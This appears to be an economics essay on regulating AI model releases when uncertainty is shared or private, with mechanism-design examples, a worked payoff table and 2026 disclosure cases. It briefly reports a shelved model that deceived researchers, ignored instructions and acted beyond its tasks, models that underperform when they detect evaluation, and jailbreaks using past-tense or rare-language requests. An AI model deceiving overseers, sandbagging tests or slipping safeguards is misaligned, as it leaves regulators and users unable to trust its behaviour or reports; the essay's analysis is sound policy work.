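# Regulating AI developers under shared and private uncertainty about their capabilities

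## The policy problem and who knows what

Regulating AI developers means deciding whether, and on what terms, a company may release a new artificial intelligence model. Governments usually have to write the rules before anyone has seen how the model behaves with millions of users. This is difficult partly because existing tests predict a model's behaviour poorly, and partly because the company that trained the model has normally run those tests and holds the evidence, while the regulator has not run them. Economists analyse the first problem with the ordinary theory of choice under risk, and the second with mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not.

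A regulator who confuses the two problems will choose the wrong remedy. It achieves little to ask a company for facts it does not have, or to pay for new research into facts the company already has on file.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They treat gaps in scientific understanding and gaps in access to information as separate causes of this dilemma. They argue that developers would still hold critical information that outsiders lack even if researchers closed every scientific gap.

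### What a regulator has to decide

Three parties have a stake in whether a model is released: the developer (the company that trains the model), the public (everyone who uses the model or suffers from its use) and the regulator. The options are to release the model, release it under conditions, or withhold it.

Companies already make this choice for themselves. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at tasks done without human help. Gangwar (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal story in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, deceived researchers and acted outside its assigned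 tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos model on a restricted basis through Project Glasswing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that restriction as a way to learn about the risks before wider deployment.

In the economic model that Guerreiro and colleagues built, a developer left to decide for itself counts only the harm that reaches it. It releases an AI system whenever the price a user will pay is at least χ times the harm it expects, where χ measures its own exposure. A planner who cares about all N households multiplies the expected harm by N + χ instead. If χ is zero, the developer ignores harm to others altogether, however well informed it is. So there is a case for a rule even when nobody is hiding information.

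### Four things the regulator cannot see

An unobserved variable is a fact that determines how well a policy works but that the policymaker cannot see. Four such variables cause most of the problems for policies on AI releases.

The first uncertainty is about what a model can do, including things its developers never intended. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Testing afterwards does not always resolve the uncertainty. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

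How well safeguards work is a separate question. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor what users do with it, but Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which users got round such training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or writing in a language that was rare in the training data. The value of a release with safeguards therefore depends on their success rate, which may be much lower than it looked in the laboratory.

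The cost of compliance includes engineers' time, delay, and features withheld from customers. The company can estimate this cost from its own records. The regulator learns about it mostly from the company, which has a reason to exaggerate if a high figure will get it a lighter rule.

The last variable is the developer's own belief about the chance of harm, rather than a fact about the model. A regulator needs to know this belief to predict how the developer will react to a rule. Suppose the law makes developers pay for whatever damage their models cause. A developer that expects little damage expects to pay little, and will release models that society would rather it held back. In the analysis by Guerreiro and colleagues, this liability rule works perfectly when the developer and society hold the same beliefs, and fails when the developer is more optimistic.

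### Who knows what

The same variable can be a mystery to everyone or merely to the government. Economists keep these situations apart.

Under shared uncertainty, no party knows the variable and all have the same evidence about it. In the biological weapons tests of 2025, for example, if a company had given regulators every result and the results still could not settle whether the model was dangerous, the uncertainty would have been shared. If the company had withheld some results, nobody would have known the answer for certain, but the company would have had better grounds for a guess, so the uncertainty would not have been shared.

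Private information means that one party, usually the developer, has evidence about the variable that the others lack. The standard examples are training data, safety problems that came up during development, and internal evaluation scores. For a time, OpenAI's staff had seen how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in tests and the public had not. Models that a company uses only internally are a more extreme case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that regulators can face with these models. To establish that a developer falls under their authority, they need facts about its computing power and its models' capabilities and uses, but they have no power to demand those facts until they have established that authority.

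A company with private information about its model, such as one alarming test result, may still be almost as unsure as anyone else about what the model would do in public. How much developers know about their own models is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one variable to another.

Information is public when every party has it and knows that the others have it. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was public once the company had confirmed it. The test results behind a decision like that can stay private, so a regulator may learn from an announcement that there is a problem but not how serious it is.

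Finally, parties may have differing beliefs, meaning that they judge the odds differently even with the same evidence. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threats he thinks AI poses to humanity. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta have dismissed such worries as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and it seems unlikely that any of them has information that would settle the disagreement if shared.

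One way to tell these situations apart is to consider what would happen if the developer and the regulator shared all their information. If the regulator's estimate changes, the developer had private information. If no estimate changes and both are equally unsure, the uncertainty was shared. If they still assign different probabilities after seeing the same information, they have differing beliefs, and further reporting will not resolve the disagreement.

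Real cases usually mix shared and private uncertainty. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can only query a model from outside. The provider has private information about how it built the model. The regulator also has to judge the model from a finite sample of its answers, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. They argue that these two obstacles compound each other, because a provider can exploit the noise in the test. Beliefs can also be private. Guerreiro and colleagues describe developers who disagree with society about the risk and whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe.

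### What it takes for a party to accept a policy

To compare policies, economists give each party a payoff, a number for how good or bad an outcome is for that party. When the outcome is uncertain, they use the expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

The economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), illustrates this and the other ideas with a bargaining example. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. A seller who truthfully reports a value of $0 gets $10 if the buyer's value is $20 and $50 if it is $100, so the seller's expected gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30.

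If the buyer and seller do not agree on a policy, the seller keeps the object and the buyer keeps the money. This outcome is called the fallback. The participation condition requires that each party do at least as well under the policy as under the fallback, so a seller who values the object at $80 will not take part in a policy that makes her sell it for $50.

The fallback for an AI release, meaning what happens if the developer and regulator fail to agree, depends on the law. If the law requires approval, the model is not released; otherwise, the company can release it as it pleases. A developer that needs approval will therefore welcome a conditional release that it would oppose if it could release the model without approval. The fallback may also be known to only one side, such as how much the company could earn by launching in another country. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement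 Point is Private Information* (2022) studies this kind of case.

The acceptable set consists of the policies that the developer, the regulator and the public each expect to leave them no worse off than the fallback, given what each knows when asked. The set may contain only the fallback, or it may contain several policies without determining which to choose. An acceptable policy can also give nearly all the gains to one of the three.

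The participation condition matters even when a government can impose rules on an unwilling company, because the company may respond by leaving the market or fighting the rule in court. Sometimes a regulator wants the condition to fail. Singh and colleagues propose an entry fee and licences whose value to a provider depends on how its model performs in tests. They set the terms so that a provider with a non-compliant model cannot expect to earn back the fee and chooses to stay out, while a provider with a compliant model expects a profit and enters.

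A separate condition, the incentive condition, rules out plans that reward lying more than honesty. In Myerson's example, a seller who values the object at $0 can claim to value it at $80. She then sells only if the buyer values it at $100, at a price of $90, so her expected profit is 0.5 × 90 = $45. Telling the truth would earn her less, an expected $30, so the mediator's fair-looking plan fails. For a developer, the condition requires that it do at least as well by acting on its true information as by pretending to have other information.

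Developers may have a reason to overstate danger, though one might expect them to play it down. Guerreiro and colleagues work out a tax that would lead a developer to make the socially best choices. It charges optimistic developers more, to make up for the harm to themselves that they fail to foresee. If a regulator based that tax on what developers say they believe, developers would have an incentive to feign pessimism.

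### Three moments at which to ask

A party's answer also depends on when somebody asks. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared ways of judging a rule that differ in the stage at which people assess their own welfare: ex ante, interim or ex post.

At the ex ante stage, nobody has learned anything yet. A legislature is at this stage when it writes a release rule before a company has trained its next model, since the company does not know what kind of model it will end up with. At the interim stage, each party knows only its own part of the evidence. For example, the developer has run its internal tests, but the regulator has not seen them. At the ex post stage, everyone has all the evidence.

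Write u(x, s) for a party's payoff from policy x when the model is of kind s, f for the fallback, and p for the chance that the model is high-danger. Ex ante, the party accepts x if

(1 − p) · u(x, low) + p · u(x, high) ≥ (1 − p) · u(f, low) + p · u(f, high).

The interim test is the same inequality with the party's own revised p, and the policy must pass it for every result the party might have. Ex post, if the evidence settles whether the model is low-danger or high-danger, the party no longer averages over the two cases. It accepts if u(x, low) ≥ u(f, low) when the model is low-danger, and if u(x, high) ≥ u(f, high) when it is high-danger.

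Acceptance gets harder as people learn more, because a policy that is better than the fallback in every state is also better on average, but one that is better on average can be much worse in a particular state. For example, a householder may buy fire insurance in January but would refuse the same contract if she knew there would be no fire that year. Under shared uncertainty, nobody has private information at the interim stage, so people accept the same policies as they would ex ante.

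Myerson shows that the time at which people choose a plan can affect which one they prefer, even when no one would walk away. One honest plan for his two traders gives each an expected profit of $16.67 before they learn their values, the most that any honest plan can give both. But under this plan, a seller who already knows that her value is $80 expects no profit, while a seller with a value of $0 expects $33.33. Another plan gives the $80 seller $5 and the $0 seller $25. That averages only $15, so both traders would prefer the first plan ex ante, but a seller who has learned that her value is $80 would prefer the second.

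Efficiency works differently from acceptance. A policy is efficient if no other would make one party better off without hurting another. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that a plan which is efficient ex ante is also efficient ex post in every state, but a plan can be efficient ex post in every state without being efficient ex ante. For example, a plan may favour the developer in the state where that hurts the public most, and the public in the state where that hurts the developer most. No change within a single state would help one side without hurting the other, but both would gain on average if the plan swapped which side it favoured in each state.

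Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone votes at the interim stage to reject a rule that is efficient even by a standard that allows for incentives. They call rules that can survive such a vote durable, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines a related question, how unequal information interacts with when the parties commit themselves. A regulator often meets an AI developer late, when the company has already trained and tested its model, knows its own results and can walk away. The interim condition is therefore the one that binds, unless the parties committed themselves earlier.

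Ex post, "everyone knows" means only that the parties have pooled their evidence, which may still not reveal the truth about the AI model. In the economic model of Guerreiro and colleagues, testing reduces the uncertainty but never removes it.

### The worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has trained a model that is either low-danger or high-danger. Before any testing, all three parties put the chance of high danger at 0.3. The three possible policies are "release", which allows the model out without conditions; "safeguards", which allows it out with restrictions and supervision; and "hold", the fallback, which prevents its release.

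| Policy | Developer (low / high) | Public (low / high) | Regulator (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 / 10 | 6 / −20 | 6 / −20 |
| Safeguards | 7 / 6 | 4 / −4 | 3 / −5 |
| Hold | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Each cell gives the party's payoff from a low-danger model before the slash and from a high-danger model after it. For instance, if the developer releases a high-danger model without conditions, it gains 10 and the public loses 20. Hold is set to zero, so the other payoffs are gains or losses relative to not releasing the model. The units are arbitrary.

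The developer earns 10 from release whether the model is low-danger or high-danger, because in this example all the harm falls on other people. Safeguards cost the developer 3 for a low-danger model and 4 for a high-danger one, which needs tighter safeguards. They also reduce the public's benefit from a low-danger model. For a high-danger model, they cut the public's loss from 20 to 4, where the remaining 4 is the harm from misuse they fail to prevent.

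The regulator cares about what happens to the public and has the same payoffs, except that supervising the safeguards lowers its payoff by 1. The table already includes this reduction, so the regulator's figures in the safeguards row are 3 and −5 where the public's are 4 and −4. Adding the regulator's column to the public's would count the same harm twice. Finding the acceptable set does not require adding columns, because each party compares a policy only with its own zero.

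The example leaves only one of the four unobserved variables uncertain, which is capability. It treats the strength of the safeguards and the cost of compliance as known, which makes the regulator's task easier. The table doesn't specify who knows whether the model is low-danger or high-danger. The payoffs and the 0.3 would be the same whether nobody knows or the developer has already found out.

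## Sorting what nobody knows from what only the developer knows

To choose its next step, a regulator has to know whether nobody knows a fact or only the developer does. It can often find this out without learning the fact itself, by asking four questions about each unobserved variable.

### Four questions about each variable

1. Who could measure it with today's methods? It may be the developer alone, an outside tester with access to the model, or nobody.
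2. Has anyone measured it?
3. Can outsiders verify the result, for instance by reproducing it?
4. Does whoever holds the result gain by hiding it?

The uncertainty is shared if nobody has measured the variable. Resolving it takes new science if no method can measure the variable, but only a test if a method already exists. If the developer has a result and has not published it, the variable is private information.

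A regulator can simply ask the developer for a result that it is able to check. If it cannot check the result, and the developer would profit from slanting it, the answer tells the regulator little. Neither the regulator's ability to check nor the developer's motive changes whether the uncertainty is shared or private.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether anyone has measured a variable, because a company that hides a result can also hide the test. But a company has to track certain quantities to run its business, such as the computing power it pays for, so a regulator can assume it knows them. For other variables, a regulator can look for clues in the company's published safety policy, which may list the tests it has promised to run.

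The table applies the questions to six variables as they stood in early December 2026.

| Variable | Who could measure it? | Has anyone? | Can outsiders verify the result? | Gain from hiding it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Developer, or testers with access | In part; tests miss some | Yes, with access to the same model | Yes, if a bad result would delay a launch | Mixed |
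| Unreleased models | Developer | Yes | Only from inside the company | Yes, against competitors | Private |
| Training compute | Developer; outsiders can estimate it | Yes | In principle, from records | Yes, against competitors | Private |
| Safeguard strength | Developer, or testers with access | Against known attacks only | Only if they can tell which version the tests covered | Yes | Mixed |
| Real-world harm | Nobody alone; many parties see fragments | In fragments | Rarely | Yes, for the developer's fragment | Mostly shared |
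| Speed of future progress | Nobody | No | Not until it happens | Yes, for internal data that bear on it | Mostly shared |

"Mixed" means the developer holds evidence the regulator lacks, but the regulator would still be unsure after seeing it. The table leaves out the cost of compliance and the developer's beliefs about risk because both are clearly private.

### Facts that developers keep to themselves

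Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Several laws and proposals use it to decide which models to regulate. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

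The error occurred despite outside research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company's computing bill covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so outsiders can estimate the total well and still be wrong about a single model.

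Lawmakers who relied on the public estimates would have misjudged which models their rules covered. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

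McCandlish also said that laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures. Each developer's compute is therefore private information, and the industry has no pooled knowledge that a regulator could use.

It is hard to say how far to trust Anthropic's statement. A low figure makes the company look good because it implies efficient training. It also supports a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. And the statement covers only "most" models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) feared that small training runs would undermine proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which the statement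 allows.

Unreleased models are another clear case of private information. Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Kaplan's charts give some idea of the size of the gap. They include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI had published a similar chart on 22 November that also included an unreleased model. Both companies disclosed this voluntarily, and Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data. A regulator who judges how advanced the technology is from the products on sale will be behind the companies and will not know by how much.

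Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements that the company started to report in September 2026: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. If that is right, computing power is a good thing for a regulator to ask about, because the developer knows the answer and others could check it.

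### What companies promise to disclose

Developers' written safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks, can help show how much of their private information developers have committed to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the item, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

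Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies differed much more on whether they would share the results of their model evaluations, with scores from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with commitments to give summaries to the public, its staff and government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%.

All twelve companies scored 0% on one item in this group, a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A regulator that relies on outside evaluators therefore has no assurance from any of these frameworks that it will see their findings.

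The scores measure the quality of companies' documents, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company would score well if it made detailed promises and broke them, and badly if it had strong internal practices but a thin framework. They cite xAI, whose framework committed it to share evaluation results, but which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI, the research group that did it, had helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what outsiders can count on being told, but a poor idea of how much the companies know.

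It also helps to separate what companies have not disclosed from what science has not yet worked out. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and calculated what a company would score if it matched them all. It would reach 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, while the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis it would reach only 39%, against a median of 17%. They suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. For example, no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts to get round them that succeed. Regulators could require companies to copy the best governance practices immediately, but it may be that no company can yet supply a well-founded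 numerical target for safeguards.

### Whether outsiders can check what companies publish

Publishing a test result may not be enough to make it verifiable, because a company can alter a model after release by retraining it, changing its hidden instructions or adjusting the filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent if it affects how the system behaves towards users and the company does not disclose it. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models, and scored the nine developers on up to 29 questions about how they label, document and test successive versions.

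The average developer earned 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest, with 8 of 37 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a query is the one that produced the published results.

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 names only families of models, so a reader cannot tell which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it tested, since it names a fixed one. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

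Outsiders could try to repeat the tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking. Some terms prohibit it outright. Others bar customers from using the service to build competing products, a rule that a company could stretch to cover benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the link between a test and the model tested is missing because of what hosts choose to publish, since one host, Replicate, already provides it. Replicate labels each model with a code computed from the model's contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the model is identical. This makes a strong case that linking tests to models is technically feasible, though a company that also changes filters and routing out of public view would have to label more than a single file.

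One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind it. The researchers had only public documents and ordinary access to the models, so they may have missed information that companies gave to regulators. The study establishes that an outsider would often be unable to tell whether a model had been silently updated, but it does not count these updates or measure how much they mattered. The developer knows which version it tested and which one it is running, so this part of the uncertainty about safeguards is private and would be easy to remove.

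### Questions that developers cannot answer either

Some uncertainty would remain even if every company disclosed its internal records. Bengio and colleagues describe several reasons why a developer's own tests can mislead it. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Good scores on standard tests do not guarantee good behaviour either. In one study, tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

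This problem is not fading as the field matures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conclude that the skills used in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Evidence about real-world harm is scattered, and no single company has all of it. A developer can see what people type into its service but usually not what they do next. A bank that sees fraud may not know that AI played a part. Bengio and colleagues write that scams and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, therefore recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release. It also finds "systemic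 opacity" in the industry about matters that developers do know, such as where their training data came from and how they tested their models.

Outsiders can measure the speed of past progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. But the speed of future progress depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

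Recent disclosures show how much uncertainty can remain after developers publish private data. OpenAI and Anthropic published charts of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about what that means. The mismatch is hard to interpret partly because later training can improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 137 against 149.

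METR's visit to Anthropic in October 2026 was close to a direct test of which uncertainty is private to the developer. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic gave it unusually wide access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's broadest conclusions about risk but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore lacks evidence that the company has, but METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen that evidence, remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Publishing it would give the public the same evidence as the company, but would not settle how fast AI research is accelerating.

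### What a wrong classification costs

Suppose a regulator demands that developers disclose something nobody knows, such as the exact probability that a new model will contribute to a disaster. Companies will probably comply by producing a number. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, so little evidence would support the number. Producing it would waste staff time, and the regulator might stop looking for a better answer because it believed it already had one.

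A regulator could also mistake honest ignorance for concealment. In the worked example, a developer that has run no tests can report only that the chance of high danger is 0.3, which the regulator already knew. If the regulator treats this as a refusal to answer and holds the model back, it will hold back a low-danger model seven times out of ten. In each of those cases, the public misses a benefit of 6 from the model's release.

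The opposite mistake is to wait for research on something a company already knows. For example, if a government had funded a university to find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, would deceive people, the university would have had no model to test. It might have spent a year testing older models while OpenAI already had the test results that Gangwar describes.

This kind of delay can harm the public. In the worked example, if the developer knows that its model is high-danger and the regulator allows release while waiting for a study, the public loses 20. If the regulator holds back a model that the developer knows is low-danger, the public misses out on a benefit of 6. The regulator could have avoided either loss by obtaining a result that already existed.

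When a regulator doesn't know whether a developer already has the information it needs, a sensible first step is to ask which tests the developer has run, before demanding results or commissioning research. A list of tests is easy to produce and reveals less to competitors than the results would. However, a company can leave a test off the list, or avoid running one that it would have to report.

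### How a test changes the class

Whether a variable is unknown to everyone or known only to the developer depends on the evidence people have at the time. Before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could have known how it would behave. The company's tests turned that shared uncertainty into private information, and the announcement that Ray reported made only part of that information public.

The worked example can put numbers on this change. Suppose the developer runs an imperfect test that flags 80% of high-danger models and, by mistake, 10% of low-danger ones. All parties started with a 0.3 chance of high danger. If the test flags the model, the developer's estimate becomes

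(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

If the test does not flag it, the estimate becomes

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.09.

A regulator who has not seen the result stays at 0.3, even if the regulator knows that the developer ran the test, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average to 0.3. The developer and the regulator now have different evidence about the same model. The developer is still uncertain, because about a quarter of the models that this test flags are low-danger.

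If the developer then shows the result to the regulator and the public, and they can verify it, everyone's estimate moves to the same value, either 0.77 or 0.09. The uncertainty is shared again, but everyone is better informed than at the start.

A change to the model can undo this. Suppose a company tests its safeguards, publishes the results and later retrains the model. The results now describe a version no longer in use. Until somebody tests the new version, the developer may know no more than anyone else about how well its safeguards work. But the developer does know that it changed the model. If it did not announce the update, outsiders will keep relying on the old results. A regulator therefore has to sort a variable again whenever the developer runs a new test or alters the model.

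## Choosing a policy when everyone faces the same uncertainty

Suppose that nobody has tested the model in the worked example. The developer, the public and the regulator all put the chance of high danger at 0.3, and none of them has evidence that the others lack. The regulator doesn't have to wonder what the developer is hiding, so it can simply pick the policy with the highest expected payoff:

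- Release: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−20) = −1.8
- Safeguards: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.6
- Hold: 0

The regulator chooses safeguards. The public and the developer also prefer safeguards to holding the model back, since their expected payoffs with safeguards are 1.6 and 6.7, respectively. The developer would rather release the model without conditions, which is worth 10 to it, but the public would lose 1.8 on average, so unconditional release is outside the acceptable set. Making the developer liable for harm can also work when everyone holds the same beliefs.

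### Where the best policy changes

The best policy depends on the 0.3 chance of high danger. If that chance is p instead, release is worth 6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p, and safeguards are worth 3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p. Release is better than safeguards when 6 − 26p > 3 − 8p, or p < 1/6. Safeguards are better than holding the model back, which is worth 0, when 3 − 8p > 0, or p < 3/8. So the regulator should allow release up to a 1/6 chance of high danger, require safeguards from 1/6 to 3/8, and hold the model back above that.

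With these cut-offs, people can agree on a policy without agreeing on an exact probability. Two experts who put the chance at 0.2 and 0.35 would recommend the same policy, although a third who put it at 0.15 would release the model and the other two would not. The public would accept safeguards up to a chance of 1/2, which is higher than the regulator would accept, because the public does not pay for the supervision.

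### What it is worth to find out

If the regulator could learn the model's danger level before choosing, it would release the model if the danger was low and hold it if the danger was high. Its expected payoff would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2, compared with 0.6 if it had to choose without knowing. The information is therefore worth 3.6, which is the most the regulator should pay for any study of this model.

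Lifting safeguards that a low-danger model does not need accounts for 2.1 of that 3.6 (0.7 × 3). The other 1.5 comes from avoiding the harm that a high-danger model does despite safeguards (0.3 × 5). More than half the value of safety testing here therefore comes from clearing low-danger models, although people usually think of testing as a way to catch dangerous ones.

Real tests are imperfect. The one described earlier flags 80% of high-danger models and 10% of low-danger ones. Using it, the regulator would hold a flagged model, which has an estimated 0.77 probability of being high-danger, and release an unflagged one, for which the probability is 0.09. The chance of releasing a low-danger model is 0.63 and of releasing a high-danger one is 0.06, so this plan is worth 0.63 × 6 − 0.06 × 20 = 2.58. The test brings a gain of 1.98, a little over half the value of certainty.

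A weaker test can be worth nothing. If it flags 40% of high-danger models and 30% of low-danger ones, the estimate rises to 0.36 after a flag and falls to 0.27 after a pass. Both figures lie between 1/6 and 3/8, so the regulator would require safeguards whatever the result. Before paying for a test, a regulator should check that at least one possible result would change its decision.

### When to wait and when to learn from use

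Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a company that waits keeps its choice open but doesn't learn how to use the technology, as it would by paying for a pilot.

A regulator also has to consider how people learn about a technology's harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm before anyone uses the technology, with learning by doing, in which people can discover harm only by using it. It also considers whether society can reverse the adoption of a technology that turns out to be harmful.

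The worked example shows why both questions matter when it runs for two equally weighted periods with the same payoffs in each. Between the periods, the regulator may learn the truth, either from a laboratory study or only through people's use of the model. The table gives the regulator's expected total payoff.

| How the truth comes out | Hold first | Safeguards first, can withdraw | Safeguards first, cannot withdraw |
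|---|---|---|---|
| Through a study | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Only through use | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

A regulator that holds the model first earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it earns 4.2 if a study has revealed the truth, or 0.6 from safeguards if it has learned nothing. A regulator that starts with safeguards earns 0.6 in the first period and 4.2 in the second. But if it cannot withdraw a high-danger model, it loses 5 again in the second period, which lowers its average payoff by 1.5.

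Holding a model back first is best only when a study can reveal its true capabilities and nobody can undo its release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the clearest case of an irreversible release because anyone can keep a copy. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't always repair the harm already done.

Gans's planner has more options than this because it chooses how widely to adopt the technology. If adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster, even for a moderately pessimistic planner who expects a loss at first. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should start more slowly than it would if there were nothing to learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Lensman, recommends gradual adoption. Gans traces their case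 for delay to the assumption that harms can be discovered in the lab, and he doubts that laboratories can find every kind of harm. For example, a study might show that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students, but not how teaching would later adapt.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once. They propose a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee against anything else the developer might learn, and that the regulator would still want to follow it later without a binding promise. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap, both of which may be hard with AI.

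### When delay costs more than it teaches

A model can lose value while everyone waits for a study. If the study is certain to resolve the uncertainty, waiting is worth 4.2 before any loss from delay, compared with 0.6 for releasing the model with safeguards now. Waiting is therefore better as long as more than a seventh of the value survives. If the study has only a one in ten chance of resolving the uncertainty, waiting is worth 0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.96 before any loss from delay, so it is better only if the delay destroys less than about 38% of the value.

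Slow studies are a problem in AI. In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes an extensive laboratory trial it supported to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

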